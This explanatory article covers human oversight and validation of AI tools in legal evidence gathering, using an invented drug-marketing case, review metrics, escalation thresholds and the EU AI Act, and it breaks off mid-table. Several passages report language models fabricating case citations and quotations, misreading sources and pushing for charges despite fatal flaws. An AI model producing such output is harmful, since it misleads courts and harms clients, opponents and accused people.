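# Human Oversight and Output Validation in AI-Assisted Legal Evidence Gathering

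## What AI-assisted evidence gathering is and what can go wrong

AI-assisted evidence gathering is the use of software to find signs that someone may have broken the law and turn them into material that a court or regulator can act on. Plaintiffs' lawyers use it to look for cases, companies use it to answer demands for documents, and agencies use it to police whole industries. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced in *FDA Launches Crackdown on Deceptive Drug Advertising* (2025) that it was already using AI tools to monitor drug advertisements. Human oversight means that people monitor this work and have the authority to stop or correct it. Output validation means measuring whether the results are accurate enough for their use, with a test that does not depend on the system that produced them.

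### One case, from the first complaint to the filing

The following example, including its numbers, is invented to show the stages. A law firm suspects a drug maker of unlawful marketing. Patients have told the firm that advertisements and sales representatives promised relief from back pain but did not mention liver damage. According to the FDA's summary, US law requires drug advertising to strike a fair balance between benefits and risks and to include major side effects, so the patients' account, if true, describes a violation.

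The firm begins with violation detection, which means using software to look for signs of a breach in text, images or data. It runs a detector over public complaints, product reviews and social media posts. *LegalLens* (Bernsohn, Semo and colleagues, 2024) describes how such a detector can work. One model tags the words in a post that name a law, a violation, the party responsible and the person affected. If it tags a violation with high confidence, a second model checks whether the post logically matches any of a set of settled class actions. Out of 200,000 posts, the firm's detector flags 600 as leads, meaning items that nobody has confirmed yet.

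During screening, a language model groups the leads and drafts a one-line summary of each, and a lawyer reads the original posts. The lawyer discards most of the leads, including some about another drug and dozens that are copies of one angry post. The lawyer then speaks to the patients behind the remaining forty, and the firm sues.

The lawsuit lets the firm demand documents from the drug maker, in a stage that US lawyers call discovery. The drug maker's lawyers now have to gather the material. They use an agent, a language model that takes several steps by itself. It searches the staff directory, opens shared folders and proposes whose mailboxes to copy. A technician copies 100,000 documents. The lawyers then classify them, because they have to hand over only the responsive documents (those that fall within the firm's requests). They may also withhold privileged documents, which the law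 protects from disclosure, such as letters between the company and its lawyers.

The firm receives what is left and has a language model write a chronology that shows, for example, when the safety team reported liver damage and when the sales team received a script that left it out. A lawyer bases a motion on the chronology, adds case law and signs it. In a criminal or regulatory inquiry, one agency may carry out most of these steps itself, often long before the other side can look at them.

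### Classifying documents and writing about them

The drug maker's lawyers can classify their 100,000 documents with a ranking model or a language model. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) explains that a ranking model learns from examples, which human reviewers create by coding some documents as responsive or not. The software learns which linguistic features go with each decision, then scores the unread documents, typically from 1 to 100, by how likely they are to be coded responsive. Lawyers call this technology-assisted review, or TAR. In the older version, TAR 1, training stops once the model's predictions agree well enough with reviewers' decisions on a control set, a separate batch kept out of training. In TAR 2, the model keeps learning from reviewers' new decisions and reorders the queue of unread documents as they work.

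Generative AI review needs no coded training examples. A lawyer writes instructions that describe what counts as responsive, and a language model applies them to each document. Reviewers code a control set without seeing the model's labels, and the lawyer rewrites the instructions until the two sets of labels agree acceptably. It is unclear how far this method will displace older ones. Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) predicted that language models would spread to many other document tasks that year but would not largely replace traditional review for responsiveness.

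Either way the model outputs a label, whereas a chronology requires it to compose sentences. Grossman, Cormack and Baron made this distinction in *Does the LLMperor Have New Clothes* (National Law Review, 2024), when vendors were promoting language models for discovery in general. They wrote that summarizing and translating may be useful, but that neither helps to find substantially all the responsive documents.

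Labeling documents and writing about them also require different checks. Because a label is either right or wrong, a person can check a random sample of labels, count the errors and estimate the error rate for the whole collection. A generated paragraph can contain kinds of errors that nobody listed beforehand, such as naming the wrong sender or describing a proposal as a decision. A low average error rate doesn't rule out an error in the sentence a motion depends on, so somebody has to trace the sentences back to their sources. This applies even when one language model does both jobs, because it can label a document correctly and still add a false explanation.

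### Four measures of a document review

If an all-knowing reader checked every document after the drug maker's lawyers had finished classifying them, the reader would have four counts.

| | Truly responsive | Truly not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 3,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Marked not responsive (the discard set) | 2,000 | 94,000 | 96,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

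Recall is the share of all responsive documents that the review found (3,000 of 5,000, or 60%). Precision is the share of documents marked responsive that are responsive (3,000 of 4,000, or 75%). Richness is the share of the whole collection that is responsive (5,000 of 100,000, or 5%), and it doesn't measure the quality of the review. Elusion is the share of the discard set that is responsive (2,000 of 96,000, or about 2%).

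This review missed two of every five responsive documents despite an elusion of only 2%. Ahmadia and colleagues list confusing elusion with recall among the common errors. Elusion is a share of the discarded documents, while recall is a share of the responsive ones, so subtracting an elusion of 3% from 100% does not give the recall. In their example of a million documents with a richness of 10%, an elusion of 5% corresponds to a recall of only 55%.

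Low recall hurts the side that requested the documents, while low precision mostly burdens the side that produces them, which spends time reading material nobody requested and checking it for privilege. Because nobody can classify every document with certainty, people have to estimate all four figures from samples, treating a person's judgment as the correct answer.

### What goes wrong, and who is harmed

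Early in the process, the main danger is a false accusation. A cluster of complaints about one drug may result from unlawful marketing or from a television advertisement that invited people to complain. On test texts written by GPT-4, Bernsohn and colleagues' best detector had a precision of about 57%, so more than four in ten of its tags were wrong. If a firm skips the screening, the drug maker has to pay lawyers to answer false accusations, and a sales representative may be wrongly named in a public complaint.

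The same risk applies to suits under the US False Claims Act, which lets private people sue over fraud against the government and share in the recovery. According to Mondaq's *AI Data Mining Is Changing FCA Enforcement*, data miners, who search public datasets for suspicious patterns, have filed more than 45% of these suits since fiscal year 2024. The Justice Department invites them to explain their methods and expects them to consider innocent explanations for outliers.

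A criminal suspect has more to lose. Freshfields' *The AI Blind Spot* (2026) describes a study in which Rory Pulvino and colleagues gave generative AI a range of prosecution scenarios. The AI consistently recommended criminal charges, even after the researchers added evidence or legal flaws that could defeat the case. Only a severe flaw, described at length from the defense's perspective, made it less inclined to recommend charges.

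Missed evidence is harder to notice than a false lead because there is no output to check. Freshfields cites a 2026 indictment in which prosecutors interpreted "surgery" and "flights" as code for the confidential dates of possible corporate deals. A ranking model trained on plainly worded emails could easily put such a message near the bottom of the queue. Deleted messages and chats on private phones never enter the collection, so no recall figure covers them. Missed evidence harms the patients in the drug case, and in a prosecution it may harm a defendant whose alibi is among the discarded documents. Summaries can also omit evidence. *Gavel* (2026) tested 12 language models on summaries of long legal cases and found that they failed mainly by leaving facts out rather than inventing them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, recalled about 64% of the expected facts on the shortest cases and 48%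 on the longest.

Invented content has attracted far more attention. Lawyers call it hallucination when a language model produces something with no basis in its sources or in fact. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes one lawyer's conduct in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York. Of the 60 cases he cited in one brief, 14 did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. After he kept filing false citations despite a warning, the judge entered a default judgment against his client.

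*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the French lawyer Damien Charlotin had collected about 1,600 court documents with AI hallucinations from 35 countries. One New York judge pointed out that such filings waste the opponent's and the court's time and money, and may damage the reputation of judges whose names appear on bogus opinions. Case citations are easy to look up, but an invented email in a law firm's internal chronology may go unnoticed until someone asks to see the exhibit.

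A model can also misread a genuine source. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test for legal agents, distinguishes this error from fabrication and gives the example of a civil code article on joint marital property cited as if it governed joint marital debts. A federal magistrate judge in New York drew a similar distinction in a sanctions ruling reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026). He counted only completely made-up citations as fabricated. He excluded real cases on the right topic whose holdings the lawyer had completely mischaracterized, though he called such citations "grossly misleading."

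Misreadings probably go unnoticed longer than invented sources, because a checker may do a quick search, see that the source exists, and move on. *When Citations Mislead* (2026) describes models that distort or overgeneralize authoritative legal material even when they are given the right documents. In the drug case, a manager's email asking whether the sales script should mention liver damage could appear in the chronology as an order to leave it out, which would harm the manager.

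Provenance is the record of where an item came from and everything done to it since. Software can lose this record without changing the text. Bales (2025), in *Document Content vs Metadata in eDiscovery AI*, warns that many tools advertised as analyzing metadata (data about a file, such as its author and date) often work only on the extracted text, and that lawyers have little or no view of which fields the software uses. The firm could have a damning sales script but no way to show who wrote it or when. A judge may then exclude the script, which hurts the patients, or admit it when it was only a rejected draft, which hurts the drug maker.

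Leaks can harm people who have no part in the dispute. The complaints contain names and diagnoses, and a paralegal who pastes them into a public chatbot discloses them to an outside company. On the other side, the drug maker's lawyers may hand over a legal advice memo because the software marked it responsive and nobody checked it for privilege. Mondaq's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks Of Using Unchecked AI In Litigation* advises lawyers that they may need to take extra steps to protect confidentiality and privilege.

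### Errors of evidence and breaches of duty

An evidentiary error leads the court to rely on something false or incomplete, or to exclude a true item because nobody can show where it came from. An ethical error breaches a professional's duty to a client, a witness, a suspect or an opponent. The two often occur together, as they did in *Flycatcher*, but either can occur without the other. When the paralegal pastes a patient's diagnosis into a chatbot, the evidence remains as reliable as before, but no later correction can undo the disclosure.

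Careful lawyers can also run a sound search and still miss the email that would have changed the verdict. They have not breached a duty by missing it, because the US federal rules, as Ahmadia and colleagues stress, require a search that is reasonable and proportionate to the needs of the case, not a perfect one. BARBRI's *Defensibility Considerations Around AI in Best-Case and Worst-Case Scenarios* similarly says that, in both manual and AI review, what matters is how the lawyers deal with a mistake and whether the whole process was reasonable.

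The duty can extend to people the lawyer has never met. In a proposed class action over wages at the clothing brand Vuori, a solo practitioner used about six AI tools to check one another's work, but they missed quotations that the other tools had invented. Law360's *Calif. Wage Suit Settles Months After Atty Admits To AI Mishap* reports that the judge struck the motion and wrote that he could not find the lawyer adequate to represent the class. The case ended when the named employee settled individually.

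### Why a person answers for the result

Courts hold a person to account in these cases because they rely on assurances that only a person can give. A lawyer who signs a document certifies that someone made a reasonable inquiry first, and a court can fine or discipline the lawyer if nobody did. A witness swears an oath, answers the other side's questions and risks prosecution for lying. Software cannot be disciplined as a lawyer or prosecuted for perjury.

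The lawyer who signs a filing also cannot delegate responsibility for it. In one New York case, a filed brief still contained the line "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text". Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) reports that the lawyer had let other people use his electronic filing credentials to file papers he did not write, review or authorize. The AI drafting served as evidence that he had abandoned duties he could not delegate.

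Putting a person in charge of checking AI output does not ensure that the check is a good one. In December 2025, an Illinois court sanctioned a law firm $50,000 and one of its lawyers $10,000 over invented case law. The drafting lawyer, a partner with eleven years' experience, had used ChatGPT and knew that other partners would review the work, according to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*. They did review it, but lead counsel did not think of checking the cases as part of his final review. The firm's written policy required meticulous review of AI output, but it did not prevent the error.

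People who classify documents also make mistakes. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalyzed data in which first-pass reviewers had rejected 34% of the documents that an expert called responsive, and the expert was fallible too. So the human check also needs testing. In the drug case, a second lawyer could code a random sample of documents without seeing any earlier decisions (blind review). For the chronology, a supervisor could plant a few false entries in a draft and count how many the reviewer catches.

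## Deciding which steps a person must approve

Three lawyers with 100,000 documents cannot approve everything the software does, so someone has to decide which steps require approval. Most investigations need a human in the loop at some steps, meaning the process cannot continue until a person approves the step. At other steps they need a human on the loop, who monitors the system while it proceeds by itself and handles the cases it escalates.

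### Four questions about each stage

Whether a person must approve a step depends on how harmful an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, whether a later step would reveal it, and what a check costs. In the drug case, if the detector flags an angry post about another drug, the error does little harm because a lawyer reads the post during screening and discards it. Paying someone to approve the detector's decision on each of 200,000 posts would be a waste.

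Sending the other side a folder of legal advice cannot be fully undone. A court may order the folder's return, but the opposing lawyers will still know what they read. A person should therefore approve the release beforehand, even if the check takes a week.

The danger is easier to overlook when an agent proposes whose mailboxes to copy, because the task looks like routine administration. If the agent leaves out a sales director's assistant, every later step uses an incomplete collection and nobody sees an error message. Meanwhile, the company may delete the assistant's emails on its usual schedule. Checking a list of names takes perhaps an hour, so a person should have to approve this step too.

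Approval takes the least effort per document when one decision governs thousands of documents. For example, a lawyer can read the instructions for a generative AI review in minutes, and a mistake in them could lead the AI to mislabel a whole category of email.

The table applies the four questions to the drug case. It is one reasonable allocation, not a legal standard.

| Stage | Decision reserved to a person | Who is qualified | What stops the process |
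|---|---|---|---|
| Screening leads | Whether to accuse a named company or person | A lawyer who knows the advertising rules and has read the original posts | Nobody can file the complaint until each allegation has a checked source |
| Collecting material | Which people, devices and folders to include | A lawyer on the case, with a technician who knows the company's systems | The agent can propose sources but cannot close the list |
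| Instructing the software | What counts as responsive | A lawyer who knows the agreed scope of the requests | The full run stays locked until the labels pass a test against blind human coding |
| Ending the review | Whether the search has found enough | The responsible lawyer, advised by someone who understands sampling | The discard set stays open until a sample meets the target |
| Handing over documents | What leaves the company | A lawyer trained to recognize privilege | The export needs that lawyer's own login |
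| Writing the chronology | Whether an entry can support a claim | Someone who has opened the cited documents and knows the case | Unchecked entries cannot go into a draft motion |
| Filing | Whether to sign | The lawyer who answers to the court | The filing account accepts only the signer's credentials |

In a criminal inquiry, the decision to accuse someone also covers decisions to search, arrest or charge, which are for a prosecutor or judge to make. The last column lists technical blocks where possible because people can skip written rules, as they did at the sanctioned Illinois firm.

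### Why one check at the end is weak

Suppose a process has five steps, each using the result of the one before. Each step is right 95% of the time if everything before it was right. The chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so nearly one run in four contains an error. If a check after each step catches and corrects 80% of its errors, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance that all five are right rises to 0.99⁵, or about 95%.

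A single final check would do equally well if it caught and corrected 80% of the faulty runs, leaving about 4.5% of all runs faulty and about 95% correct. A final reviewer is unlikely to catch that many, because some errors are invisible by then. For example, a chronology contains no trace of a mailbox that nobody copied. If the reviewer cannot see errors from the first two steps but catches 80% of the runs with later errors, only about 88% of runs end up correct. A final check also means more rework, since correcting an early error requires repeating everything that followed, and it comes too late for documents that have already gone to the other side.

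These figures assume that success at one step doesn't change the odds at the next and that a check is equally likely to catch any error. Real errors often share a cause. If the drug maker's staff used a code name for liver damage, the model may miss the code name while searching, classifying and writing the chronology. Shared causes concentrate errors in fewer runs. In the extreme case, all five steps are right together or wrong together, so 95% of runs are correct without any check and the other 5% are wrong at every step.

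Checks catch fewer errors when they fail for the same reason as the steps. Reviewers who read the model's summaries instead of the documents will miss whatever the summaries leave out. If their catch rate drops from 80% to 40%, the chance of completing five steps without an uncaught error falls from 95% to 86%. Checking with more software may not help either, as the Vuori wage case showed.

### Every item, a sample, or only the doubtful ones

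Having a person approve every item works well for short lists where each entry can do serious harm, such as the people named in a complaint or the authorities cited in a brief. It is poorly suited to thousands of similar items, because each one adds work and reviewers tire.

Lawyers can approve a sample when there are many similar decisions and a single error would do little harm. The sample shows whether the error rate is acceptable, but checking it doesn't fix errors in the other documents. If 20 of 500 sampled labels are wrong, the lawyers know that roughly 4% of the collection is mislabeled, but not which documents. To correct the rest, they have to change the instructions and run the review again.

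With escalation by confidence threshold, the software accepts answers above a set confidence level and sends the rest to a person. This method suits tasks where errors are concentrated among low-confidence answers. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) describes such a system for sorting legal cases. A simple model based on word frequencies scores every case, a language model rescores the uncertain ones, and any that remain uncertain go to a person.

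The right threshold for human review depends on costs. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, weighs the cost of an undetected error against the cost of human review. Suppose a review costs $4 and a missed error costs $200. If the reviewer always finds the error, review pays for itself whenever the chance of an error exceeds 4/200, or 2%, so the software should escalate anything below 98% confidence. If a missed error costs $20,000, as the release of a privileged letter might, the limit drops to 0.02%. Hardly any model is reliable enough to justify 99.98% confidence, so in practice a person has to approve every item.

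Escalation also needs a sample of the items that the software accepted. Without one, nobody would discover the errors the model made confidently.

### Whether 98% confidence means 98%

A threshold is useful only if the confidence scores are calibrated, which means that about 98% of the items scored at 98% are right. Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. To calculate it, they group items by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

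Language models often do badly on this test when they state their own confidence. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), a study of medical records, a model's stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.278, meaning that confidence and accuracy differed by almost 28 percentage points on average. The scores made the unreviewed records look worse than they were. Their estimated error fell below 5% only after people had reviewed 84% of the patients, but their real error had fallen below 5% 21 percentage points earlier. Estimates based on calibrated confidence closely matched the real error. Poor calibration wasted reviewers' time in this case, but an overconfident model would have let errors through.

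A model that finds the most relevant documents can still be poorly calibrated. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) tested models on choosing studies for literature reviews, a task much like finding responsive documents. The models that found nearly all the relevant studies often had some of the worst calibration. Adding a second model as a critic improved calibration substantially, even when the pair found few additional studies. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), however, cites research in which models' stated confidence was sometimes a better signal than the probabilities they assign to the words they produce.

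A firm can set the threshold by testing it on hand-labeled documents that were not used to build the system. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) does this for data extracted from invoices and order forms. The user chooses a maximum error rate, and a statistical test selects a threshold that should keep errors among the accepted items within that limit. A person reviews all items below the threshold.

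Such guarantees can fail when the new material differs from the test items. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), which applies a similar method to models that grade other models' answers, assumes in its proof that the test items and the new ones are independent draws from the same population. This assumption fails if, for example, lawyers set the threshold on emails and then receive 10,000 text messages. They should test the threshold again for each new kind of material. Even a valid guarantee covers only the overall error rate, so the errors in a 1% error rate could include every email from the drug maker's safety team.

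### A simulated agent in legal discovery

*Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery* (Sinha, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2026) tested escalation on an agent that decides which documents are privileged. The agent plans the task, retrieves documents, classifies them and writes the log of what the company is withholding. Each step depends on earlier output. If the agent mistakes an in-house lawyer for a sales manager, for example, it may mark that person's legal advice as safe to hand over in hundreds of documents, and the finished log will look complete. Sinha and colleagues call this "trajectory collapse." When the agent worked alone, it made its first error at step 3.2 on average, in a process that averaged 7.8 steps.

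They proposed four layers of verification:

- Before the agent starts, a small classifier estimates whether the available tools can carry out the request. If the estimate is below 70%, the request goes to an attorney.
- At each reasoning step, the software compares the proposed action with the average outcome of 20 simulated continuations. If the action promises too little progress, the agent discards it and tries again.
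- Before the agent changes a record or sends a document, the software rehearses the action and checks it against a list of prohibitions. For example, it blocks the release of a document marked "Attorney Eyes Only" to anyone who isn't counsel.
- The agent classifies each document ten times. If the answers disagree too much, it stops and an attorney decides.

The study compared an agent working alone, an agent with three different limits on disagreement, and attorneys reading every document. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers built a synthetic collection of 5,000 documents and set aside 30% of them for evaluation. Two attorneys supplied the correct privilege labels.

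| Arrangement | Privileged documents wrongly cleared for release | Documents sent to attorneys |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 8.3% | 0% |
| Escalation above 0.7 | 5.1% | 12.4% |
| Escalation above 0.5 | 3.2% | 23.7% |
| Escalation above 0.3 | 1.7% | 47.9% |
| Attorneys read everything | 0.4% | 100% |

With the middle limit, the agent wrongly cleared 61% fewer privileged documents than it did alone. Sinha and colleagues also estimate that this setting would save 76% of attorney hours at a risk comparable to full manual review. That comparison is doubtful, because the agent's error rate of 3.2% is eight times the attorneys' rate of 0.4%. In a collection with 2,000 privileged documents, the agent would wrongly clear 64 and the attorneys 8. The 76% figure is the share of documents that no attorney read, and it may overstate the hours saved because the escalated documents are probably harder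 and slower to judge than the rest.

Even with the strictest limit, when attorneys read almost half the collection, 1.7% of the privileged documents got through. One likely reason is that all ten classifications can agree on the wrong answer, and then nothing triggers escalation. The paper also gives a recall of 0.88 for the middle limit without naming the category. If this is recall of privileged documents, the process failed to recognize 12% of them, which is hard to reconcile with the 3.2% that got through unless it withheld most of the unrecognized documents for another reason. The researchers did not test the four layers separately, so it is unclear which ones helped.

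A synthetic collection lets researchers compare arrangements on the same documents, with known answers and without exposing confidential information. The result is reasonable evidence that more escalation reduces wrongful releases, but it cannot predict the rate in a real company's email. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their collection may lack the jargon, encoded attachments and multi-party privilege questions of real cases, and they did not measure how often the two attorneys agreed. Their 95% confidence interval for the middle limit, 2.5% to 3.9%, accounts for chance variation within the synthetic collection but not for how that collection differs from a real one. A firm would have to set its own limit using documents its attorneys have labeled. The researchers suggest starting at 0.4 and recalibrating monthly.

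### What the EU AI Act requires

European law will make human oversight compulsory for some public uses of AI. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output, override or ignore it, and stop the system. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer with too little scrutiny. Article 26(2) of the Act requires deployers, the organizations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

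Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each output, so a human on the loop can satisfy it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law may waive this two-person requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the Act's focus on providers because it doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias.

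These duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists many of these systems by use. Point 6(c) covers systems that law enforcement authorities use to evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations and prosecutions. Point 8(a) covers systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. It also covers similar uses in out-of-court dispute resolution when the outcome has legal effects. The annex also lists systems that help authorities examine asylum and visa applications, including by assessing the reliability of the evidence.

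The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret the entries on evidence and courts narrowly. Software is high-risk if it helps police decide whether a recording is a deepfake or a witness is credible. Software that searches, groups or transcribes the same material, or arranges it in a timeline, falls outside point 6(c). The draft also excludes a tool that builds a chronology for a judge, as long as it doesn't analyze the evidence or draw conclusions from it. This condition is hard to meet when a language model writes the chronology, because the model has to interpret an email to describe it as a proposal or an order.

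Adding a human approver doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category, according to the summary of the draft in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. Splitting one system into several agents doesn't either, because the Commission would assess them together.

The two entries on evidence and courts mainly concern public authorities and the companies that supply them. According to the Commission's draft, point 8(a) doesn't cover parties, their lawyers or the experts they hire, but it may cover an expert working under a court's instructions. Point 6 doesn't cover purely administrative proceedings, and a competition authority acting as an administrative body isn't a judicial authority. If the drug case took place in Europe, these two points would not cover the law firm's or the drug maker's document tools.

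None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the application date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 either way. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one of the planned technical standards for high-risk systems had been published, the one on quality management.

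### The case for fewer approvals

Human approval is slow. At one minute per document, reading 100,000 documents takes nearly 1,700 hours. While approval is pending, patients may keep taking a drug without knowing its risks. People also make mistakes, as the first-pass reviewers in Cormack and Grossman's data did. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* warns that passing a case to a person does not guarantee an improvement, and recommends showing the reviewer the passages behind a decision instead of only a score.

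A check can even make the results worse. In the five-step example, suppose that reviewers still correct 80% of the errors but also wrongly change 1% of the correct answers. The chance of a correct result drops from 95% to 91%. If they wrongly change more than about 4% of the correct answers, the process would be more accurate without review. That threshold falls as the model improves, to about 0.8% for a model that is right 99% of the time.

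This is a strong argument against having people approve every label in a large collection, especially if a test on the firm's own documents shows that their changes don't improve the result. It is much weaker for the decisions in the checkpoint table. There are few of them, so approving them adds little cost or delay, and several cannot be reversed.

The cost argument also depends on whose losses are counted. The drug maker saves money when its lawyers read fewer documents, but the patients lose if the documents they miss would have proved the patients' case. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore set the threshold too low, so the other side has good reason to ask how the company chose it.

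## Detecting possible violations and screening the leads

Before the firm in the drug case accuses anyone, it has to find out which of its 600 leads describe real violations. Most probably don't, even if the detector is good, because real violations are rare among the posts it scans.

### How a text detector works

Bernsohn and colleagues, several of whom worked at the case-finding company Darrow, built an early detector that uses two models. The first is a small language model that they trained on labeled examples. It labels each word as beginning a tagged phrase, continuing one or belonging to none. Given a post that reads "The sales rep never mentioned liver damage to my mother," it should tag "never mentioned liver damage" as the violation, "the sales rep" as the violator and "my mother" as the victim. The tag for the law stays empty because the post doesn't mention one.

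After a post receives a high-confidence violation tag, the software pairs it with summaries of settled class actions, one at a time, and the second model classifies each summary as supporting the post, contradicting it or doing neither. A supporting match suggests that the person in the post may have a claim on that settlement. Because this stage depends on earlier lawsuits, it would find no matching settlement for a new kind of fraud.

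Bernsohn and colleagues scored both models with F1, a single figure that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low when either precision or recall is low. A detector with 100% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of 18%, although the plain average would be 55%. The best tagging model had a precision of 56.6% and a recall of 70.3%, which gives an F1 of 62.69%. The best matching model reached 81.02%, averaged over four areas of law, and did worst on wage claims (68.5%).

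GPT-4 wrote most of the data. It summarized real class action complaints and legal news, then turned the summaries into imitation reviews and social media posts, which legal annotators checked for missing tags and invented content. Three annotators did poorly at telling the generated texts from human ones, so the imitations were probably good. But GPT-4 built the tagging texts around violations, so the tagging score measures how well the model marks the right words in such texts. It gives little indication of how often the model would flag an ordinary angry post. The matching dataset was also small, with 312 examples.

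Tagging scores were lower in a competition later that year, described in *LegalLens Shared Task 2024* (Hagag, Harpaz and colleagues, 2024). The organizers removed near-duplicates from the data and masked company names, because models had been learning the names instead of the task. They retrained the two original models, which scored 38.1% on tagging and 80.7% on matching. The best scores among the 38 teams were 41.6% and 85.3%. The two test sets differ, so the fall in tagging from 62.69% to 38.1% isn't an exact comparison, but the first test was probably easier.

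The winning tagger scored 73% on laws and 63% on violations, but only 4% on the party responsible. A tag counted only if it covered exactly the right words, and the masked names may have made the task harder. Even so, a lawyer couldn't have used its tags for the responsible party to decide whom to accuse.

These scores are out of date. The August 2023 version of GPT-4, given nine examples to imitate, scored an F1 of about 14% on tagging, and a current model would probably do far better. Even with a higher score on test posts, the firm would not know how many of its leads are real, because that also depends on how common violations are in the material.

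### Why a good detector produces mostly false leads

Suppose the firm collects 100,000 complaints, of which 500 describe real violations. Its detector flags 90% of those 500 (its recall) and 5% of the rest (its false-alarm rate). A second screen then checks every flagged complaint, with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

| | Real violations | Other complaints | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
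| All complaints | 500 | 99,500 | 0.5% |
| Flagged by the detector | 450 | 4,975 | 8% |
| Still flagged after the second screen | 405 | about 498 | 45% |

Although the detector's false-alarm rate is only 5%, 92% of its flags are wrong, because 5% of the many harmless complaints is far more than 90% of the few that describe real violations. If 10,000 of the 100,000 complaints described real violations, about 67% of the same detector's flags would be right. A precision figure from one collection therefore doesn't carry over to another.

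The second screen greatly raises the share of leads that are real, but it also discards another 45 real violations, so the two steps together find 405 of the 500, a recall of 81%. The calculation assumes that the two screens make independent errors. If half of the detector's false alarms were sarcastic posts that the second screen always passed, about 2,740 false leads would get through, and only 13% of the remaining leads would be real. A person who opens the whole discussion or checks a public record is less likely to repeat the detector's mistakes than a second model that reads the same post.

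### Companies that sell leads

Darrow, founded in Israel in 2020, sells possible cases to law firms. It describes a five-stage process in which its staff choose a type of violation that public data can reveal and build AI agents to look for it. The agents collect data and search for patterns across sources. Legal analysts then test the patterns against the law and write a memo on the alleged facts, the evidence, the number of people affected and the likely damages. In its *FAQ*, Darrow also claims that experienced legal professionals review the AI's findings and that it delivers no "unverified intelligence."

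Some of Darrow's leads are easier to verify than an angry post. LawNext reported in May 2026, after a company briefing, that Darrow checks corporations for 164 kinds of legal weakness. One is a cookie banner that offers "accept all" but no more specific choices, which a lawyer can confirm by opening the website. The company's figures on results are harder to interpret, because none of them is the share of leads that turned out to be true. Darrow said it had identified over $10.3 billion of legal exposure in a year, of which $7.7 billion became active cases within the year. But a lawsuit shows only that a lawyer thought the claim worth filing, and Darrow itself offers these claims to lawyers. For one matter in the demonstration, the platform listed 220 comparable cases, of which 27% had ended in a court-approved settlement and 26% in judgment for the defendant.

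Darrow also has a financial interest in what happens to a lead. Kauflin (2025), in *This AI-Fueled Startup Is Helping Attorneys Find New Class Action Lawsuits*, reported in Forbes that the company takes a cut of the attorneys' fees when lawyers win cases that began with its research. The money passes through Don Bivens, an Arizona lawyer who joins such cases as co-counsel. Arizona lets law firms share fees with non-lawyers, which ethical guidelines in at least 47 states prohibit. Darrow says its arrangements vary by jurisdiction and some customers don't work with Bivens. Darrow and Bivens both deny that the company has any say in lawyers' decisions, and Bivens adds that a lawyer who let a non-lawyer influence those decisions would face disbarment.

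A fee that depends on the outcome discourages hopeless cases, because a lost case pays nothing. But it also rewards weak claims that end in payment, since some defendants settle to avoid the higher cost of a trial. The dating app Bumble agreed to a $40 million settlement in a case that Darrow had found, but it denied the allegations, so the settlement doesn't establish whether the company broke the law. A firm that buys a lead should repeat the screening itself and ask the seller how many of its last hundred leads the analysts rejected, and how many of the others failed later.

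### Manure on snow

Researchers at Stanford used satellite images of farms to measure what happens to leads from detection to legal finding. In February and March, Wisconsin generally bars large livestock farms from spreading liquid manure on any field, or solid manure on frozen or snow-covered ground, because the manure can wash into rivers and wells. In *Detecting Environmental Violations with Satellite Imagery in Near Real Time*, Chugg, Rothbacher and colleagues (2022) had at least two people inspect each training image and draw boxes around any manure. An object detection model learned from 1,813 labeled instances to draw boxes on new images and give each a confidence score.

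The researchers sampled 60 detections from early 2022 in each of three confidence bands and examined the images. They confirmed 20% in the lowest band, 32% in the middle and 61% in the highest. Some of the unconfirmed detections were repeats of an event they had already counted. People looking at the same images the software had analyzed could confirm that a dark patch looked like manure, but not that it was manure or that anyone had broken the law.

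The next winter, Rothbacher, Rodolfa and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection*, sent detections to the Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources, which enforces the ban. Staff at the central office first compared the images with summer ones to discard detections that were really shrubs, buildings or roads. Regional specialists then visited the sites or contacted the farmers.

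| Stage | Detections | Share of those sent |
|---|---|---|
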